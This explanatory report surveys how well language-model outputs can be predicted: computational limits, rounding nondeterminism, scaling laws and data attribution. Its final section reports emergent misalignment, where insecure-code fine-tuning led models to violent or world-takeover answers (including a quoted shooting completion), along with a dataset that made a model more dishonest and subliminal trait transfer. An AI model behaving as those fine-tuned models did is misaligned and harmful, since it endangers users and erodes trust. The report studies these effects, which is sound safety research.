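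Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and we want to know where it ends up after a list of n swaps. A person would follow the swaps one at a time, but a transformer that answers immediately has to combine them all within its fixed number of layers. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class where the depth may grow with the logarithm of n, no single transformer can answer correctly for lists of every length. Similarly, if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of n, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Theorists generally believe that TC⁰ is smaller than both classes, but according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, whether TC⁰ equals P was still an open question in August 2026.

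Even if the conjectures are true, they are little help in predicting the output for any particular prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the theorem doesn't give the length at which a given model will start to fail. The limits also rule out only exact solutions, so a model could still be right most of the time. In the cup problem, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. A model with dozens of layers might therefore have enough depth for long lists, but training may not have found weights that use it this way.

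Real models also represent each value with a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. In theory this makes them weaker still, because it limits them to what AC⁰ circuits can compute. These circuits have no threshold gates and can't tell whether most of the bits in a long string are ones. Again, this limit applies as inputs grow without bound, and the inputs people use may be too short for it to matter.

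Depth can matter for short questions too. To name the birthplace of a novel's author without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to identify the author in one layer and find the birthplace in a later one. If it identifies the author only after the layers that could look up the birthplace, it may fail even though its weights store both facts. A researcher could test for this by finding the first layer whose activations identify the author, copying those activations into an earlier layer, and checking whether the answer improves. This could explain a failure that the theorem doesn't cover, since two steps are far too few for its limit on long inputs to apply.

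### How written steps, memory and tools raise the limit

A model that writes out its reasoning gets another forward pass for each token. In the cup problem, it can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass handles only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

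| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All tasks like the cup problem, but none that need much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly those in P |
| Unlimited | Any problem that a computer can solve |

The proofs show how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer uses the text it writes as the machine's memory. At each step, it writes a token that records which symbol the machine wrote and which way the machine moved. It adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current position, then looks back to the last time the machine was there and reads the symbol the machine left.

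This shows that suitable weights exist, given some idealised assumptions about attention, but not that training will find them. The upper limits in the table don't depend on training. For example, no choice of weights lets a model with about log n written steps solve a problem outside TC⁰. Each step also takes computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that it would be practical to run a large model when the number of steps grows as a high power of n.

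A looped transformer adds steps without writing text, by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that, in the same number of rounds, such a model can do any deterministic calculation that a model with written reasoning can do. Someone trying to predict the looped model's answer has no written steps to read.

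External memory and tools raise the limit further. If a model writes a short program for the cup problem and a computer runs it, the model needs only enough depth to write the program. The final answer then depends on the computer and the data the program reads, as well as on the model's weights. With unlimited memory, some questions about what the system will eventually do have no general method of solution.

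The limits on a single pass are therefore most useful for predicting a model that has to answer immediately. For a model that reasons at length or uses tools, a forecaster also needs to know how many steps it may take and which tools it can use.

### How rounding changes a reply

In exact arithmetic, a model at temperature 0 would always give the same reply to the same prompt. But computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers.

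Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16 (BF16), which has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256. Adding the two 1s first gives exactly 2, so 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

A forward pass contains many sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into parts and add in parallel. The order of addition depends on the type and number of GPUs, the kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic), and the batch (the set of prompts processed together). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores each time it is run.

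Usually this doesn't change the chosen token, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. In the first run, the two tokens' scores differed by ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125. Neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could have caused the flip. The two replies could then differ more with every token.

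### How large the differences are

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature 0. They ran each model in 12 configurations (two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes) and in three number formats. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, had the largest spread in accuracy on any one test. The table gives its standard deviations across the 12 configurations on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

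| Format | Bits stored for the digits | Accuracy on AIME (points) | Reply length on AIME (tokens) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.04 |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 1.12 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The large spread in accuracy on the AIME partly reflects the test's small size, since each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Individual replies were unstable on both tests. On MATH500, over 90% of problems produced different text in at least two configurations under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32. Models that didn't write long reasoning were steadier, as one would expect if longer replies give more chances for a near tie. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under BF16, reply length on the AIME varied by only 211 tokens.

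Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities directly by running the same prompts 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, using four models and four kinds of processor. They tracked the ten most likely tokens at each step and compared runs only up to the point where their texts diverged. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities across runs differed by less than 0.01%. For about 1%, the difference reached 5%.

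The affected tokens were mostly those with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the effect on a token's probability p depends on p. Under the softmax formula, a small change δ in the token's score changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.125 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points but a probability of 99% by about 0.1. Fu and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could use this to judge how vulnerable a reply is from a single run, by looking for steps where several tokens have substantial probabilities.

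Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. This may be because Fu's group used a single GPU and Yuan's used two or four, but neither group tested this explanation.

### Making replies repeatable

The simplest remedy is to run the model in FP32, but Yuan and colleagues report that this doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies diverged. Higher precision makes divergence rarer, but it can't guarantee identical replies because the order of addition can still vary.

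Another remedy is to fix the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that changing batch sizes are the main reason hosted models give different replies at temperature 0. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model, which the user can't see. The company published kernels that keep the same order whatever the batch size. These make replies repeatable on a given system, but they run more slowly because they can't always split up the work in the fastest way.

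To predict a long reply exactly, a forecaster needs to know the weights, the prompt, the number format, the kernels, and the type and number of GPUs. The forecaster must also know the batch, unless the kernels are designed so that it doesn't affect the results. At temperatures above 0, the forecaster also needs the random seed and the method of drawing tokens.

### Why predicted distributions hold up better

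A single flipped token makes a prediction of the exact text wrong. If each token in a 5,000-token reply had a one in 1,000 chance of flipping, the whole reply would match the prediction less than 1% of the time. A predicted distribution is much less fragile. In the example of "know" and "have", the word predicted from the first run would be wrong in the second, but the predicted probabilities would be off by only about three percentage points.

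Averages over many replies vary even less. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average accuracy across six configurations. For the DeepSeek model on the AIME under BF16, the standard deviation was 1.7 percentage points with 16 replies per problem and 0.4 with 64. With 64 replies, the standard deviation under FP32 was no lower, at 0.7, which suggests that most of the remaining variation came from random sampling rather than rounding. Small rounding errors could in principle add up over thousands of tokens and shift an average, but on this test they seem largely to have cancelled out.

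## How well can outputs be predicted from the training data?

The easiest thing to predict about a network before training is its average loss on new examples. Simon and colleagues explain that, within a family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law in the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. In its simplest form, this scaling law is L = A·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computation, and A and b are constants, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor. If training runs with 1 and 10 units of computation reach losses of 4.0 and 3.6, the factor is 0.9, and the forecast for 1,000 units is 4.0 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9.

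The constants come from small training runs, not from an analysis of the data. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet predict the exponent b from the dataset and architecture across realistic settings. They nonetheless argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They compare it to the parts of physics that describe a gas without following each molecule.

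One example is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss as the weights vary. When each update uses the whole dataset and the learning rate is η, sharpness tends to rise during training and then stay near 2/η. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the updates overshoot by more and more once λ exceeds 2/η. The 2/η result is a precise prediction about training, but it doesn't help predict how the network will answer a question.

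### From loss to skill

Even a correct forecast of the loss may not show what a model will be able to do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of solving the problem rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Small models would all score close to zero, so their scores would give little basis for predicting how well larger models will do.

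*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with loss. After a suitable transformation, the results closely fitted a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, notes that as models scale, some skills appear suddenly, some get worse, and some get worse and then better. Choosing the performance measure carefully removes some, but not all, of this irregularity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved problem.

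*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that loss tracks capability, even across different architectures, as long as the models train on the same data. Two models with equal loss but different training data may have quite different skills.

### Treating one output as a function of the data

To predict a single output, researchers give each of the n training examples an importance vᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. An importance of 1 means the example counts as usual, and 0 leaves it out. The training procedure 𝒜 turns a list of importances v into weights, and a measurement φ turns the weights into one number, such as the loss on a test question. (In *Concept Influence* (2026), attribution can go through a concept inside the network.) The model output function combines the two:

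f(v) = φ(𝒜(v)).

Computing f exactly for a new dataset requires retraining the network. Most data attribution methods instead approximate f with a linear function around the full dataset, where every importance is 1. They start from the trained network's actual output and predict only how it would change. The predicted effect of removing a group of examples is then the sum of the predicted effects of removing each one, an assumption known as additivity.

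### The influence function

The influence function is the slope of that line. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive it by supposing that the weights ŵ minimise the average training loss R(w) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, w), where L(zᵢ, w) is the loss on example zᵢ. At the minimum, ∇R(ŵ) = 0. Adding a small amount ε of example z's loss moves the minimum to ŵ + Δ, where

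∇R(ŵ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, ŵ + Δ) = 0.

For a small change, ∇R(ŵ + Δ) ≈ HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Ignoring still smaller terms gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, ŵ). Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The measurement therefore changes by about

(1/n) · ∇φ(ŵ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, ŵ).

The rightmost gradient measures how strongly the example pulled on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts the removal of that pull into a movement of the weights, which is larger where the loss is flatter. The leftmost gradient converts that movement into a change in the output.

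Take a model with one weight, y = wx, trained on the points (1, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 9) with the loss ½(wx − y)². The best weight is 24/6 = 4, so the model outputs 20 for x = 5. To predict how removing (1, 2) would change that output, we use the loss gradient at that point, x(wx − y) = 2, the Hessian, which is the average of x² and equals 2, and the derivative of the output with respect to w, which is 5. The predicted change is ⅓ × 5 × ½ × 2 ≈ 1.67, giving an output of 21.67. Retraining on the other two points gives w = 4.4 and an output of 22.

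The formula does worse on (2, 9). It predicts that removing this point lowers the output to 18.33, but retraining gives 15. The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same, but this one point supplies two thirds of it. In a dataset of thousands of examples, removing one usually changes the curvature very little.

### Influence functions before 2025

Influence functions come from classical statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They require the inverse of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so researchers had to approximate it. One method, LiSSA, approximates the inverse through thousands of small corrections. Another, EK-FAC, replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices.

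A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached a unique minimum, when engineers often stop earlier and a network's loss can have many minima. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates were fragile in deep networks and often didn't match the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that the estimates instead approximate how the existing network would adjust to losing an example if it had to stay close to its current weights and outputs. This makes the estimates meaningful, but it doesn't make them good forecasts of retraining.

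Zhu and Cangelosi's own tests on four image datasets gave linear datamodeling scores of 0.43 to 0.50. These scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual outputs after retraining.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel is a linear regression that predicts a network's output on a given input from which examples were in its training set. To fit one, researchers retrain the network on many random subsets of the training data and record the output each time. A penalty pushes most of the regression's coefficients to zero. The predictions are good, but fitting a datamodel can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

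Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, needed only a handful of trained networks. Their method has five steps:

1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its weights, near their trained values. Each training example then matters only through its gradient.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to make it much shorter. This roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
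3. Score each example with a standard formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier for which the effect of removing an example is well understood. An example tends to score high if its gradient resembles the test input's and the network was unsure of its label.
4. Combine the results from several networks trained on random subsets, to smooth out differences between training runs.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero so that the smallest disappear, since an output usually depends on only a few examples.

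On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK matched datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom keep the straight-line approximation but calculate its slope exactly, by applying the chain rule to the whole sequence of training updates. Their method, MAGIC, first calculates how the chosen output depends on the final weights. It then goes back through the updates one at a time, reloading the weights and the batch of examples used at each one, and calculates how changing the importance of each example in the batch would have affected the output. It adds up these effects over the whole run. The method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

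MAGIC was far more accurate than earlier methods. For a small image classifier trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it scored 0.96 at predicting the effect of removing a random 1% of the data, while the best earlier method scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights fine-tuned (trained further) on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true losses, which the rank correlation doesn't measure. Approximations that need less compute still do poorly on language models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 for its own method on a fine-tuned model with 14 million weights.

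These scores depend heavily on the test. Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over five random seeds, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed much less and kept the seed fixed, so their numbers are not directly comparable. MAGIC requires smooth training, in which small changes to the importances have only small effects on the slope. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjusting before MAGIC can be used.

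Analysing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. For a single removal of training data, retraining takes less computation and gives the exact answer. MAGIC is useful for predicting the effects of many different removals on the same output, because one calculation covers them all.

### Studying many outputs at once

MAGIC needs one backward pass through training, called a replay, for each output, so analysing 500 outputs takes 500 replays. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces methods that need fewer. A replay can start from a mixture of several outputs, and it returns the same mixture of the influences on those outputs. The methods use a limited number of well-chosen mixtures, plus one extra forward calculation for each mixture, to estimate the influences on every output separately.

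The table shows the linear datamodeling scores for 500 outputs. SPELL is a method designed to maximise this score. The language model was fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

| Method and replays | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| SPELL, 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
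| MAGIC, 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

A tenth of the replays therefore gives less than half of MAGIC's score. SPELL beat the other low-compute methods, but predicting many outputs accurately still takes a lot of compute.

Their other method, MAGE, recovers the table of influences as accurately as possible overall. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its overall relative error was only 16%, yet its datamodeling score was 0.34. The two measures can differ this much because outputs with large influences dominate the overall error, while the datamodeling score counts every output equally.

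### Where the straight line fails

All these forecasts are most accurate when the new dataset is close to the original. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. The score didn't fall for the fine-tuned language model, perhaps because fine-tuning changed the model less.

Random removals are also easier to predict than deliberate ones. Suppose a fact appears in exactly two training documents, and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing one document has almost no effect, so a method that adds up separate effects predicts almost no effect from removing both, but a model trained without both would not learn the fact. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, points out that tests on random subsets may miss such cases, even though predicting the effect of removing many closely related examples is one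 of the most important uses of attribution.

Gunn addresses this by adding curved terms to the straight line. The second-order terms describe how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. A dataset of a trillion examples has far too many pairs to store, so Gunn's method keeps random summaries of the terms, computed by a modified version of training. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. The computation required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.01 would take something like 10,000 times the computation of ordinary training, before counting smaller factors. So far, Gunn has checked the stability condition only in minimal experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model.

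### Attribution over a full training run

Most of the language-model results above concern fine-tuning, which is much shorter than training from scratch. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million weights, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The larger model still solved all 200 test problems that add and then multiply.

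MAGIC failed on the full training run of the smaller model. As it worked backwards through training, the numbers it computed grew by 0.4–0.5% per update. Over 30,518 updates, steady growth at that rate would multiply them by more than 10⁵⁰, too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic, and almost half of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced usable numbers, but their datamodeling scores were only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds, neither clearly better than chance.

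Predictions were much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four saved versions of the larger model, trained each for another 100 updates, and predicted the effect of removing some of the new data. The typical score was at least 0.99 for three of them and at least 0.86 for the fourth, whose updates covered the period when the skill was just appearing. For the smaller model, predictions over 400 updates scored −0.08, though that test also used a different batch size.

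The rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other training runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the rank correlation between the old and new scores was at most 0.09. Broader patterns were more stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

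Lee and colleagues also deleted whole categories of data and continued training to see which kinds mattered most. After they deleted the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lost familiarity with the format as well as the skill. Still, attribution seems better at identifying which kinds of data matter than which individual documents do.

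### Same data, different networks

The random seed also affects a network's outputs, so the training data alone can at best predict their average across seeds. Researchers call a training setup underspecified when it can produce networks that do equally well on familiar inputs but behave differently elsewhere. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech recognition model that differed only in the random seed. Their error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on new recordings from the collection used for training, but differed by up to 8.57 points on another collection, Common Voice. The version that did best on the first collection did worst on Common Voice. All six started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. Small differences in hardware arithmetic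 may also have contributed.

Language models trained with different random seeds may become more alike late in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared such models' next-token probabilities. The models quickly became similar early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly became similar again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions were more alike for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and those that carry most of the meaning. Such studies are limited to fairly small models because each seed requires a new training run. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten seeds at each of five sizes, but the largest models had only 410 million weights.

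In some settings, outputs seem to depend much less on chance once the training data are fixed. Simon and colleagues cite work in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same starting noise. How much the seed matters has to be measured for each kind of model, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### When the training data are secret

When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can use almost none of these methods. MAGIC needs the batches and the intermediate weights from training. TRAK needs the gradient of every training example, and datamodels need the data for repeated retraining. Even a comparison of two models' losses is less informative about their skills if outsiders don't know whether the models were trained on the same data.

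Owning some of the training data isn't enough to predict a model's outputs either. Gunn's example is an artist who wants to know whether a model would have produced a particular image without their work in its training data. The artist can supply the work, but only the developer has the rest of the dataset. If Gunn's method proves practical for large models, a developer could do the compute-heavy calculation once and then answer such questions without publishing the data. The artist would still have to trust that the developer had used the real dataset.

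An outsider could instead study a similar model with public training data. The rankings of individual blocks barely carried over between Lee and colleagues' training runs, so the similar model is unlikely to show which documents shaped a secret model's answer. It might give a better idea of which kinds of data did.

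## Why do some trained behaviours surprise people who have read the training data?

People who can read all of the training data often fail to predict what a model will learn from it. The clearest cases come from fine-tuning, where the dataset may have only a few thousand examples. Since 2025, researchers have found many small datasets that change how a model behaves on subjects that never come up in the data.

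### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code with security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers were about killing people or taking over the world. They named this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of such answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

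*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that two control datasets had no such effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code in an educational setting, which provided an innocent reason for the flaws.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where the effect reappeared, and on 12 open models. Since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, they trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code and compared the two. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

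The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored, for two random seeds. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
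| Seven others | 4–120 | none | none |

The same code made some models hostile and left others almost unchanged, so nobody could have forecast the result from the data alone. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (r = 0.67), but size can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two most affected models in the original study had only 32 billion weights. The length of training also matters. By step 8 of 40, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of the coding task, but it showed no significant misalignment until soon afterwards.

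A single misalignment rate can also hide how a model's behaviour has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

### Why would code change a model's character?

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations. One is that a model trained on human writing has learned to imitate many kinds of author. Code with undisclosed flaws is more likely to come from a malicious author than from a helpful one, so training on it strengthens the malicious character in all contexts. The educational control supports this, since a teacher may have good reason to ask for flawed code. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that activation directions for character traits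 form early in the original training and can still steer the finished model. This shows that fine-tuning could strengthen such characters, but not that training on insecure code works this way.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning erases earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more, though they caution that these models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Forgetting alone also doesn't explain why the control models trained on secure code behaved differently, because that training should cause forgetting too.

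A third possibility is that "give harmful answers" is easier to learn than "give harmful answers only about code". Zhang and colleagues tried many learning-rate schedules when training a model on risky financial advice, but found none that taught the narrow task without the broad effect. However, in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models learned most of the narrow task before the broad effect appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the broad solution being easier to learn.

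Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. Their regressions accounted for 20–50% of the variation between questions. But fitting these regressions requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so they can't be used to predict misalignment before training.

### Old bird names and favourite soups

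Later examples didn't involve harmful training data. In one, models trained on outdated names for birds began to behave as if they were living in the 19th century. In another, a model trained on harmless preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as his favourite soup and composer, began to identify as Hitler. Owain Evans, who worked on several of these studies, discussed this model in a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

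The idea that models infer an author fits these cases well. Suppose one author in 10,000 is from the 19th century, but such authors are 100 times as likely as others to use each of the old bird names. After three independent names, the odds that the author is from the 19th century are 100³/10,000, or 100 to 1. Similarly, each of Hitler's tastes is common, but very few people share all of them. An auditor who checks the examples one at a time would find nothing wrong.

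Such surprises also occur in commercial models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic found, only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data gives a reader even fewer clues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student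 names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and gave a mathematical argument for why a shared start helps. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) present versions of it. Suppose both models start from weights w₀, and the teacher acquires its trait in one small step of size ε in the direction d, so that w_T = w₀ + εd. The student then learns to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input x, with the loss

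½‖f(x; w) − f(x; w_T)‖².

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of f(x; w) with respect to the weights at w₀. For a small step, f(x; w_T) ≈ f(x; w₀) + εJd, so the gradient of the student's loss at w₀ is about −εJᵀJd. With learning rate η, the student's first step is

δ ≈ ηεJᵀJd, which gives d·δ ≈ ηε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step δ therefore can't point away from the teacher's step d. If the teacher took a gradient step to reduce some loss T, then d points along −∇T(w₀), and the student's step changes T by about ∇T(w₀)·δ ≤ 0. To a first approximation, the student moves towards the trait or stays where it is, whatever the input x.

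For example, a network might have one adjustable weight, a, and two outputs, 2a and 3a. Training the teacher on the first output raises a from 1 to 1.1. A student that also starts at a = 1 and learns to match only the teacher's second output has to raise a too, which raises its first output. But if the student's first output were −2a, the same training would lower it. In a real network, the starting weights determine how the outputs are linked.

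Li and colleagues tested the idea on a teacher network that was trained to classify handwritten digits and also had some extra, untrained outputs. A student network trained only to copy those extra outputs on random noise became much better than chance at classifying digits, but only if it had the same starting weights as the teacher.

### Is a shared start necessary?

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that language models can pass on traits to models that didn't start from the same weights. The researchers fine-tuned small Pythia models to prefer an animal, trained student models on numbers the fine-tuned models generated, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unmodified models. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control, and by how much these students typically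 exceeded their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

All four groups had far more such students than chance would produce. Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and architectures, so the small-step argument gives only one of the reasons for it. Sharing starting weights made transfer much stronger in the Pythia models but not in the OLMo models, where pairs with the same starting weights but different training text showed no more transfer than pairs that shared neither.

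Tang and colleagues also tested whether the order of the numbers matters by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each one. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. An auditor could in principle notice the unusual frequencies, but couldn't tell from them which animal the student would come to prefer.

This result counts against a rival explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). The paper treats the teacher as a random network that scrambles its preference into numbers. On this view, only a student with the same starting weights can recover the preference, and shuffling the numbers should destroy it. Earlier experiments on larger models fit both predictions, but the Pythia results contradict them.

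Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work that found it at every LoRA size after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data.

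Still, the effect can weaken sharply when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) changes. One student model trained by Nief and colleagues mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, against 8.9% before training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences can also drift when the training data carry no trait. A shift is therefore weak evidence of the effect without a matched control.

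### Measuring a trait before training

A model's activations can give some warning if the forecaster knows which trait to look for. Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, are directions in the activations that stand for traits such as malice or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). To find one, researchers average the model's activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't.

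They can then score a training example before any fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* gives the formula as

v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector, a is the activation, x is the prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model gives already. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the two activations are (3, 2) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0) and the score is 1.2. A positive score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait.

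*Concept Influence* tested these scores on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. The scores worked well for bad medical advice and extreme opinions, which are fairly close to malice. They were less reliable for mathematics answers with deliberate mistakes, where a simpler score that leaves out y′ sometimes failed completely. These tests measure how well the scores rank examples, and ranking is easier than predicting how strongly a trait will appear.

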